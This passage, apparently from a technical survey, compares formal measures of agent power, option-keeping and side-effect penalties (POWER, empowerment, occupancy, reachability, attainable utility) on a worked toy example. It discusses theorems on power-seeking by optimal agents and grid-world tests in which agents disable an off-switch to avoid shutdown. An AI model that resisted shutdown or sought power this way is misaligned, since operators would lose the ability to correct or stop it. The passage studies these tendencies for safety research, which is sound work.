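A terminal state scores zero here, as it does under empowerment, because it leaves the agent with one action and one result forever. No state can score lower if the weights are zero or positive, so the occupancy agent avoids death, though it will accept some risk of dying for more variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave a pole-balancing cart a positive weight on state entropy and made half of its track unreliable. The cart spent more time on the unreliable half, which significantly reduced its life expectancy in some settings.

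Kiefer objects that death scores zero only because of how the model represents it. A dying body dissolves into its surroundings, a physical state of much higher entropy, so an agent that truly sought entropy should find death attractive. The model avoids this result by dividing the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, a division Kiefer regards as a hidden constraint to stay alive. The objection is strongest when β is positive. If only action entropy counts, a corpse scores zero however it decays, but only because the modeller has already decided whose actions count.

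Food and fuel have no value of their own under the principle. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put agents in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner, where every step used a unit of energy. The occupancy agent went almost directly to food when its energy was low and roamed when it had plenty, entering all four rooms over a long run. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, while a random walker starved before it had explored much. The traveller's can of fuel likewise matters only for the courses it opens, so using it up is no loss if the far side offers more courses.

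Weighting state entropy creates a different problem, because the agent then gains from variation that it doesn't control. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes a single irreversible choice. One action reveals an unknown fact about the world, and the other sends the agent to one of two states at random. With equal weights on the two kinds of entropy, the best occupancy policy takes the informative action one third of the time, at every discount rate. The informative action leads to one result and the noisy action to two, and the policy makes these three courses equally likely.

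The random wind that reduced the far region's empowerment to zero makes the region more attractive to an occupancy agent with equal weights. The agent has nine actions there with nine possible results each, or 81 combinations per step, so it values the region twice as highly as before. Setting β to zero doesn't make the region's value depend on control, because the nine useless actions still provide the same action entropy and the agent still crosses with probability 5/9. A negative β would penalise unpredictable results, and at β = −1 the windy region would have zero value. Kiefer notes that negative weights make the principle approximate empowerment but depart from its original spirit.

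In practice, how strongly noise attracts the agent depends on how far ahead it looks. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that agents inside jumped to random neighbouring squares. A higher β drew the occupancy agent into that room, but a higher γ, which makes the agent look further ahead, kept it away because it couldn't reliably reach food from there.

State entropy can also include the movements of others. In another of their experiments, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time. With equal weights, the agent almost always left it open, giving up use of the lever so that the pet could roam.

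### Leaving or staying at a food source

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared the occupancy agent with an empowerment agent and one based on *active inference*, a theory in which an agent seeks states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. In the four-room world, an empowerment agent looking five steps ahead went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and the active-inference agent also stayed in a small part of the world. In a pole-balancing task, both kept the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it widely from side to side.

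Kiefer thought this comparison unfair to active inference because the agents could see everything relevant, so the part of the theory about resolving uncertainty played no role. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested the three approaches again with hidden food. Their world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can hold 30 units of energy, uses one per step, gains 15 when it finds food and dies at zero. At each step, a full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it, and otherwise relies on a belief that grows less certain with time. The occupancy agent used action entropy alone. The active-inference agent had an equal preference for every state except death.

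The occupancy agent often travelled between the two corners. It wandered widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The active-inference agent settled near one source, where it could eat and check on the supply, and it lived a long time.

Part of this difference could come from randomness, because that active-inference agent always took its best action and the occupancy agent did not. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote therefore varied how strictly the active-inference agent followed its preferences. As they made it stricter, its survival rose steadily, but the spread of its visits fell from the equivalent of about fifteen equally used squares to about two. At one setting, the two agents acted about equally randomly and lived about equally long. There, the active-inference agent made 3.8 trips between sources per thousand steps, while the occupancy agent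 made 13.3, more than the active-inference agent made at any setting.

So random action alone doesn't explain the travelling. The occupancy agent varied its choices when it had energy to spare and acted more directly when it didn't, which let it reach the other corner without starving. That doesn't make it the better agent, since covering ground is close to what it was built to maximise, and a stricter active-inference agent lived longer. The experiment also doesn't test irreversible gains, because an agent that walked to the other corner could always walk back. Leaving a food source used energy and made the agent less certain about food, but didn't permanently remove any options.

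The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight moves away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not run a ten-step version because it would have taken too much computation. A longer horizon would have included the second source in the agent's score, but might not have made it travel, since in the two-region example looking further ahead keeps an empowerment agent from leaving.

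## POWER: averaging over possible goals

Empowerment and path entropy don't include goals, so they don't distinguish a future that someone might want from one that nobody would. *POWER*, which Turner and colleagues prefer to empowerment, accounts for goals without assuming a particular one. A state's score is how well an agent with a randomly drawn goal could do from that state, averaged over many draws. The capitals set the measure apart from power in the everyday sense.

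### The best an agent could do, on average

The definition is

POWER_D(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate, and R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over D. V*_R(s, γ) is the *optimal value* of s, the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from s.

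Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The weights on the later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so dividing by that sum gives an average reward per step. Without the division, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects only that state's reward forever. If the agent can reach any of k states in one step and stay there, it goes to the one with the highest reward. Its POWER is then k/(k + 1), because k random points cut the interval into k + 1 pieces of equal average length, and only one piece lies above the highest point.

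POWER also depends on how much time the agent can spend in a place. Turner and colleagues give an example with two places. The agent starts in the first, where it can stay, but it has to leave the second after each visit. If the second place is better, the agent can be there only every second step. The first place's POWER is 2/3 when γ is near 0, the same as if the agent could stay in either place, but falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Endpoint empowerment would be 1 bit at every horizon.

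POWER depends heavily on the choice of D. If D always puts a reward of 1 on the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has the highest POWER.

Turner and colleagues also define the *share of goals* for which an action is optimal in a given state. This is the probability that some optimal policy for R, drawn from D, takes that action there. POWER is defined for states rather than actions, so comparing two actions by POWER means comparing the states they lead to. Turner and colleagues call the action that leads to more POWER the more power-seeking one. In the two-region example, that action usually isn't optimal for most goals.

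### Scoring the crossing

In the lasting version, where the fuel keeps, give each of the thirteen places an independent reward between 0 and 1. Let h be the best reward at home, m the best in the far region and e the reward at the entry. A traveller who settles at home collects h at every step. One who crosses collects e for one step and m from then on, which averages (1 − γ)e + γm after discounting. Three short expressions then give both scores:

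POWER at home = average of max[ h, (1 − γ)e + γm ]

POWER at the entry = average of m = 9/10

Share of goals for crossing = probability that (1 − γ)e + γm is greater than h

| Discount rate | POWER at home | POWER at the entry | Goals for which crossing is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 32% |
| 0.85 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 63% |
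| Near 1 | 0.929 | 0.900 | 69% |

The two scores agree only when γ is between about 0.81 and 0.88, where both favour crossing. Below that range, POWER favours crossing but most goals favour staying, and above it the reverse is true.

When γ is near 1, the one step at the entry hardly matters, so home's POWER is the average best of thirteen draws, or 13/14. It can't be lower than the POWER beyond the pass, because a traveller at home can still cross. For nine goals in thirteen, the best place is beyond the pass, and travellers who wait lose a little reward once, which vanishes when averaged over an endless future. For the other four in thirteen, the best place is at home, and travellers who have crossed lose about 0.09 per step forever. POWER averages the sizes of these losses, so the minority of goals decides the ranking. The share of goals ignores the sizes, so even a single wasted step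 makes waiting count as the wrong choice. Turner and colleagues accordingly compare POWER to a mean and the share of goals to a median.

When γ is near 0, the traveller cares only about the next place it will be in. It can choose from five, and the entry is the best of these for one goal in five. POWER leaves out the reward of the state being scored and counts only from the next step. That step offers nine places from the entry and five from home, so crossing scores 9/10 and staying 5/6. But the wider choice doesn't affect the traveller's decision, because it comes on the second step and the traveller considers only the first.

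POWER and the share of goals differ in when the agent learns its goal. The POWER of a state is the reward per step that an agent could expect if it learned its goal on arriving there. The share of goals describes agents that know their goals before they move. POWER with a high discount rate is therefore a reasonable guide for a traveller who expects to receive a task tomorrow. The share of goals is more useful to an observer who wants to predict what a traveller will do today but doesn't know the traveller's goal.

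If no task ever arrives, an agent that keeps choosing the state with the most POWER has the same problem as the fuel-holding empowerment agent. When γ is near 1 in a deterministic world, no move can raise POWER, because the agent could already reach any state where it might settle after the move. Reversible moves leave POWER unchanged, and irreversible moves either leave it unchanged or lower it. When γ is lower, a move can raise POWER by bringing the agent closer to good states.

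Turner and colleagues give their own counterexample in an appendix. An agent chooses between two moves. One leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the best of three final destinations. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the best of two. The agent can reach both of the second state's destinations from the first state too, so the move with more POWER gives up nothing in the long run. But that move is optimal for only one goal in three, because the agent benefits from it only if the extra destination is the best. For the other two thirds of goals it is a detour. Staying at home in the lasting version is the same kind of detour.

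The other versions of the example confirm this explanation. In the expiring version, a traveller who spends the first step at home has only four places left, with a POWER of 4/5, so POWER favours crossing at every discount rate. Crossing is optimal for the same share of goals as in the lasting version, because a traveller who knows its goal either crosses at once or never crosses, and so gains nothing from fuel that keeps. In the losing version, where the far region has only two places, both scores favour staying. When γ is near 1, home has a POWER of 6/7 and the far region 2/3, and crossing is optimal for one goal in three.

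### Rearranging the rewards

The POWER figures depend on independent, evenly spread rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold for any distribution, so they compare each reward function with its own rearrangements, which assign the same reward values to different states. The set of all rearrangements is the function's *orbit*. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements strictly support it as strictly oppose it. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, whose rearrangements are also distributions.

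In the lasting version, the highest of thirteen different numbers falls in the far region in nine thirteenths of the possible arrangements. The 69 per cent figure for γ near 1 therefore doesn't depend on the even spread, and would be the same for any thirteen different numbers if all arrangements were equally likely.

Proposition 6.9 concerns keeping options open. It compares two actions, a and b, in the same state, and requires the futures open after a to contain a copy of those open after b. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every course open after b into a course open after a. The proposition has two parts, both of which hold at every discount rate:

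- If the agent can never return to its present state after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.
- If the agent can enter the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions now, then a is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to do it. This case is easy because the robot gains nothing by breaking the vase. If the vase held the key to another room, breaking it would be an irreversible gain, and the futures with an intact vase might no longer contain a copy of the futures with a broken one.

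For the same reason, the proposition doesn't settle the lasting version. The traveller can eventually reach thirteen places from home, more than it can reach in the far region. But it can reach nine places in a single step from the entry, more than it can from home. So neither set of futures contains a copy of the other.

Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1. Only the states these agents visit in the long run affect that average. Suppose that one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and that the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be best. Then, for most reward functions, optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set. Here we need to count only the patterns that stay in one place, because moving back and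 forth between two places is never strictly better than staying in the better one. The far region has nine such patterns and home has four, so for most reward functions optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the far region as at home.

The theorem applies in particular to forks where each branch cuts off the other, as in the expiring version. At such a fork, the larger branch tends to be optimal and to have more POWER, so the two scores agree. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. The theorem's conditions don't depend on whether the agent could later turn back. It predicts the branch with more long-run states, even if only the smaller branch lets the agent undo all of its later moves.

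Turner and colleagues' best-known illustration is Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the game's rules but ignore its score and let the reward function vary. If going left means immediate death, it leads to a single terminal state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now. Favouring survival is different from favouring reversible moves, because a surviving Pac-Man also eats dots that it can't put back.

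### What the results assume

The results attach reward to states, so they depend, like the earlier counts, on how the modeller describes the world. If the traveller could paint a tent at home in any of ten colours and the state recorded the colour, home would have forty states instead of four. Crossing would then be optimal for 9 goals in 49, or 18 per cent, when γ is near 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave. The theorem favours entering Dreamland even if the agent can do nothing there but count sheep.

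The result also changes if goals can depend on whole courses of events. If each complete course has its own independent reward, crossing first is optimal for 9 goals in 29 over two steps, and for close to 5 in 9 over many steps. A far-sighted occupancy agent also crosses with probability 5 in 9, because both calculations count courses. If instead every place has the same nine buttons and goals reward particular sequences of button presses, each first press begins equally many sequences. Each first press is therefore optimal for 1 goal in 9 wherever it leads, and instrumental convergence disappears. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, regards the reliance on discounted state rewards as a limitation and works with final outcomes instead.

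Counting rearrangements also treats them all as equally likely. Real goals tend to have more structure. If the traveller wants water, for example, and every far place has it, the nine places aren't nine independent chances of finding something good. In the extreme case, all the places in a region share a single randomly drawn reward. When γ is near 1, crossing is then optimal for half of all goals instead of 69 per cent. Staying home still gives the higher POWER, 2/3 compared with 1/2 in the far region. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

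The agent must also know its current state, how the world responds to each action and what its goal is, and it must find the best policy without error. A real traveller might not know what lies beyond the pass. Turner and colleagues note that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of its situation, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also define a version of POWER for agents that can't find the best policy. Randomness is a further difficulty because irregular probabilities can prevent one set of futures from being an exact copy of part of another.

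### Decision-makers that don't optimise

The results depend less on optimal choice than these assumptions suggest. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with any procedure that picks an outcome and has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Rearranging keeps different settings different, so each setting that favours A has its own partner that favours B, and at least as many settings favour B as favour A.

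If n rearrangements work and their results never coincide, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour the alternative. The far region contains two separate copies of the four home places, so when γ is near 1, at least twice as many arrangements of reward favour ending up there as favour ending up at home. When all the rewards differ, the actual ratio is nine to four.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate retargetability with a simplified Pac-Man game whose outcome is a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

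| How the agent chooses | Favours fruit | Favours the ghost | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random, with better outcomes much likelier | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that seeks the worst outcome avoids the ghost as often as one that seeks the best, because two of the three outcomes are fruit. A far-sighted traveller looking for the worst place to live would also cross for nine goals in thirteen. The tendency therefore doesn't require the agent to be good at getting what it wants. But it does require retargetability, which an agent lacks if it picks the ghost whatever its setting.

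Which choice most settings favour also depends on whether changing the setting retargets the next action or the final outcome. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If changing the setting retargets the first action, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down. But suppose every action except climbing down led to immediate death. If changing the setting retargets the final outcome, most settings would then favour climbing down. Similarly, the traveller has four ways to spend the next step at home and one way to cross, so retargeting the next action favours staying. But there are four places to settle at home and nine beyond the pass, so retargeting the final outcome favours crossing.

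Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to discuss agents that learn. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards couldn't retarget it to another one. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the values of the two items makes it leave. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will show stronger tendencies of this kind. They argue from the game's structure and DQN's known failure in it, and didn't train new agents to test the argument.

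Turner has since argued more generally that instrumental convergence depends on how agents generate and select plans, as well as on their environment. The environment determines what an agent can reach and what it must give up to get there, but any claim about what most agents will do also assumes something about how they choose plans. The one-way pass, for example, doesn't determine whether the traveller will cross. A traveller with a fixed rule against irreversible moves would stay at home in the lasting version under every reward function. This wouldn't contradict the theorems, because changing the rewards could never retarget that traveller to the far region.

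## Penalties for lost options, and the scores compared

A traveller with a fixed rule against irreversible moves stays at home whatever lies beyond the pass. A less rigid design lets the agent make such moves at a price. Researchers in AI safety have built penalties of this kind because designers rarely manage to list everything that a system should leave alone while it does its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples of irreversible acts. A robot crossing a room may break a vase that stands in its way, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. They want a penalty that is large enough to send the robot round the vase but too small to stop the cooking. At each step their agent receives

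r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the agent's current state, and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The deviation d measures how far s has departed from s′, and β sets the weight given to d.

### Charging for lost states or for changed abilities

The simplest deviation measure checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call it unreachability. If we ignore travel time, it takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible move, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. They replace it with *relative reachability*:

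d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max[ R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ]

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In a deterministic world without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In that case, the formula gives the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The "max" sets gains to zero, so a newly reachable state never offsets a lost one.

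*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its task and charge it for any change in how well it could do on them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i by taking action a now and then pursuing i as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rise in ability is penalized as much as an equal fall.

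The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designers should have given the agent. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the hope that an agent able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one. This worked well in small grid worlds, where Turner and colleagues normally drew 30 random reward functions, but five were enough to prevent side effects.

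Krakovna and colleagues divide the attainable-utility sum by the number of goals, which puts it on the same scale as relative reachability. They also point out that the two measures are close. Suppose each state has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the state is reached and 0 otherwise. The value of each goal is then the reachability of its state, and the measures differ only in whether they count gains.

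### What the crossing costs

To score the two-region example, give each place one such goal, leave out discounting, and compare crossing with spending the step at home.

| Version | Places within reach after staying | Places within reach after crossing | Lost by crossing | Gained by crossing | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4/13 | 4/13 |
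| Expiring | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4/13 | 1 |
| Losing | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4/6 | 4/6 |

Crossing gains nothing in the lasting version, because a traveller at home can already reach the far region. In the expiring version, crossing keeps nine places reachable that the traveller would lose by staying, and attainable utility adds these nine gains to the four losses.

The oddity is clearer if we add a cliff at home. In the expiring version, a traveller who steps off it dies and loses the four home places, which are the only places they could still have reached by staying. Both measures therefore give the fall a penalty of 4/13. Relative reachability gives the same penalty for crossing into nine new places, and attainable utility gives a penalty more than three times as large for crossing.

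Turner and colleagues' own scaling gives the same ratio. They divide the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so the penalty for losing everything is 1. The penalty for crossing in the expiring version is then 13/4.

The agent may still find it worthwhile to accept these penalties, though. Suppose the task gives a one-time reward of 1 for reaching the far region. With Krakovna and colleagues' averaging, a traveller in the lasting version crosses whenever β is below 13/4 under either measure. In the expiring version, the limit is still 13/4 for relative reachability but falls to 1 for attainable utility. Attainable utility, which counts gains, therefore discourages crossing most in the version where waiting forfeits the most.

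Discounting changes the penalties a little. With a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty for crossing in the lasting version is 0.28 under relative reachability and 0.35 under attainable utility. The attainable utility penalty is higher because it also counts the change from bringing the far places nearer. Even a step between home places now has a small penalty, since it puts the place just left one step further away.

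### Why a gain should cost anything

Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing gains looks strange, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. They do it to discourage agents from avoiding being switched off. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it acts. Compared with being shut down, hiding from its operators improves its prospects on nearly every auxiliary goal and harms none, so a penalty for losses alone would not apply to hiding.

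They tested this in a grid world where the episode ended early unless the agent disabled a switch within two steps. With the full method, the agent left the switch alone. With a variant that penalized only decreases, it disabled the switch, though it passed the other four tests. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result when they compared the agent with one that had never acted. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change did not.

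The off-switch has the same structure as the expiring version. In both cases, an agent that does nothing soon loses most of the states it could reach, and one timely act preserves them. A formula based only on reachable states can't distinguish an agent that evades its operators from a traveller who gets the fuel before it spoils, so a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown has to accept a high penalty on the crossing too. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference can get in the way of desirable change. Some later designs have gone back to penalizing only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an agent that estimates the value of several imagined goals and averages only the negative changes. Its penalty in the expiring version would be 4/13.

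### Compared with what?

The baseline used so far, called *stepwise inaction*, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last move. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with two others: the starting state, and the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. In one test, a dish of sushi travelled along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would have become unreachable once the customer ate it. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because an intact vase was a lasting difference from that baseline. The stepwise baseline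 avoided both problems. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for every penalty and task, so the results show the best behaviour each penalty allows, not what a designer would get on the first attempt.

Changing the baseline to the starting state reverses the result for the expiring version. The traveller starts with good fuel and thirteen places within reach. Staying loses nine of them, for a penalty of 9/13, while crossing loses four, for a penalty of 4/13. Under both penalties, crossing now scores better. The traveller uses the fuel in time for the same reason that an agent steals the sushi, which is to prevent a loss that would otherwise happen. If the baseline is instead never having acted, the penalty for the first step is the same as under stepwise inaction, but it applies again at every later step because the traveller never returns home.

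Stepwise inaction has its own fault, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a driver on a winding road who will crash if he does nothing. Since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway, he is not penalized for spilling it. The expiring fuel is a milder case. The baseline already includes the loss of nine places, so the traveller who lets it happen is not penalized.

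Researchers disagree about how well these penalties work beyond small examples. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes them as limited to simple settings like grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state. That description seems fair for exact relative reachability, which needs the reachability of every state from every other. But it understates the reach of attainable utility preservation, which Turner's thesis extends to complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules) with no loss of task performance.

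### Counting the goals an agent can attain

A more recent measure borrows from both penalties but rewards ability instead of charging for its loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI system to protect the power of the people it works with, and they take a person's power to be the capability to attain many different goals. A goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about. The capability C for goal g in state s is

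C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ × E[ C(next state, g) ]

The average E assumes that the person is pursuing g, and C is 0 if the world ends with the goal unmet. This makes C a discounted probability of success. Individual power adds up the capabilities and takes a logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that unreliable success counts for less, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, which gives each of four goals a one-in-two chance, is worth nothing. They derive the form of the sum from axioms, including that an unreachable goal adds nothing and that powers add up across unconnected games. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*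 (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), calls the measure a compromise between reachability and attainable utility.

The driver of the truck with loose steering reaches any chosen one of four destinations 70 per cent of the time, which gives log₂(4 × 0.49), or 0.97 bits. Welding the joint is irreversible, but it raises the measure to 2 bits. Unlike empowerment, the measure can also fall when options are added, because a person who chooses imperfectly is less likely to get the item they want from a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best menu length as about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 items.

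In the two-region example, each place is again one goal and the traveller chooses perfectly. When γ is near 1, home in the lasting version has log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits and the entry has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. These values match endpoint empowerment over two or more steps. Discounting favours the entry because most of the far places are two steps from home. With ζ = 2, crossing scores higher whenever γ is below about 0.71.

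However, attaining a goal doesn't require controlling it. In the windy version of the far region, where empowerment is zero, a traveller who waited would eventually drift to the right place. With γ at 0.9, the measure would still give 1.58 bits there, compared with 2.90 bits in calm weather.

### The scores side by side

When a table cell contains two figures, the first is the score for crossing and the second is the score for staying. Both penalties use the stepwise inaction baseline.

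| Score | Lasting | Expiring | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint empowerment, one step | Cross (3.17, 2.32 bits) | Cross (3.17, 2.00) | Stay (1.00, 2.32) |
| Endpoint empowerment, two or more steps | Stay (3.17, 3.70 bits) | Cross (3.17, 2.00) | Stay (1.00, 2.58) |
| Sustainable empowerment | Cross (3.17, 2.00 bits) | Cross (3.17, 2.00) | Stay (1.00, 2.00) |
| Trajectory empowerment and path entropy, two steps | Cross (6.34, 4.86 bits) | Cross (6.34, 4.00) | Stay (2.00, 4.46) |
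| Maximum occupancy, γ near 1: chance of crossing on the first step | Cross (56%) | Cross (nearly 100%) | Stay (nearly 0%) |
| POWER, γ near 0 | Cross (0.90, 0.83) | Cross (0.90, 0.80) | Stay (0.67, 0.83) |
| POWER, γ near 1 | Stay (0.90, 0.93) | Cross (0.90, 0.80) | Stay (0.67, 0.86) |
| Share of goals for crossing, γ near 0 | Stay (20%) | Stay (20%) | Stay (20%) |
| Share of goals for crossing, γ near 1 | Cross (69%) | Cross (69%) | Stay (33%) |
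| Capability-based power, γ near 1 | Stay (3.17, 3.70 bits) | Cross (3.17, 2.00) | Stay (1.00, 2.58) |
| Relative reachability, cost of crossing | Stay (0.31) | Stay (0.31) | Stay (0.67) |
| Attainable utility, cost of crossing | Stay (0.31) | Stay (1.00) | Stay (0.67) |

In the losing version, every score favours staying. In the expiring version, every score favours crossing except the two penalties and the one-step share of goals. In the lasting version, half the scores favour crossing and half favour staying.

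Part of this pattern follows from how the futures overlap. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that if one state's possible futures include all of another's, then every measure that never falls when futures are added must rank the two states the same way. Such measures can disagree only when neither set includes the other. Strictly, neither set includes the other in any of the three versions, since a traveller who wants to be at the entry right now is better off across the pass. But most of these scores treat all places alike, so a copy of a future counts as much as the original. Home contains a copy of a two-place far region, and a nine-place far region contains a copy of a home without fuel. In the lasting version, neither contains a copy of the other. Home leads to more places, but the entry leads to nine of them sooner, and how a score ranks the two depends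 on how its designers handled that trade-off.

### Four choices that split the lasting version

The horizon can change which option a measure favours, but it is the easiest choice to overlook because looking further ahead sounds like an improvement. Endpoint empowerment and POWER favour crossing at short horizons and staying at long ones. The share of goals, which describes agents that already know what they want, does the reverse. Path entropy favours crossing at every horizon.

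A measure can also count either endpoints or whole paths, and this choice can change which position scores higher. Over two steps in the same world, home leads to more endpoints than the entry does but has fewer paths.

A score may also value an option either for being available or for being used. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates *potential* empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a state, from *effective* empowerment, the control its behaviour actually exerts. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to a peak where many trails begin and stays there, while a hiker who maximises effective empowerment sets off down one of the trails. The traveller who holds on to fuel is like the hiker who stays on the peak. But home's score of 3.70 bits comes from a mix of actions that visits all thirteen places equally often, so a traveller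 who followed it would end up in the far region nine times in thirteen, the same 69 per cent for which crossing is optimal when γ is near 1. The two scores support opposite choices in the lasting version, although they describe the same journeys.

Capability-based power favours holding if the traveller drives alone, but the answer changes if someone else drives. If a passenger names the destination and the driver would never cross, the passenger can attain only the four home places and has 2 bits, not 3.70. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of irreversible orders depends on this point. Their AI system has a reason to ask for confirmation, because the person can still change course while it waits, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. In one example, where the person makes a mistake one time in ten and γ is 0.99, the system does best to act after the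 order and a single confirmation.

The baseline explains the penalties' verdicts. Inaction has a penalty of zero by definition and no penalty is negative, so a penalty measured from inaction can never favour acting. The baseline therefore fixes the "stay" verdict in the expiring version before any places are counted, and that verdict is not evidence that crossing leaves the traveller worse off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related distinction, noting that these methods use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a value for judging performance. Subtracting losses from gains would instead give crossing a score of −4 in the lasting version, +5 in the expiring version and −4 in the losing one. These scores give the same verdicts as far-sighted POWER and endpoint empowerment over two or more steps.

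The subtraction would not show which options have gone, as the penalties do. Suppose the far region in the expiring version had four places. The traveller would swap four places for four others, and empowerment would be 2 bits either way. The relative reachability penalty would be one half, and the attainable utility penalty would be the full 1. Krakovna and colleagues say this is why they did not base a penalty on empowerment. An agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase on the belt in its place might leave empowerment unchanged.

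### Options that serve no goal

All four choices concern how to count options. A fifth choice is whether the options matter to anyone. For instance, counting the ten colours of the painted tent as separate states at home would raise the penalty for crossing in the lasting version from 0.31 to 40/49, or 0.82, even though there would be no more places to lose.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine this gap by connecting trajectory empowerment to capability-based power. The link between them is *goal revelation*, the amount that an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove a chain of bounds:

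B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to outcomes ≤ trajectory empowerment

The third term is the influence that the person's actual behaviour exerts, and empowerment is the most it could ever be. B is a floor calculated from capability-based power. With N equally likely goals that no single course of events can satisfy together,

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N

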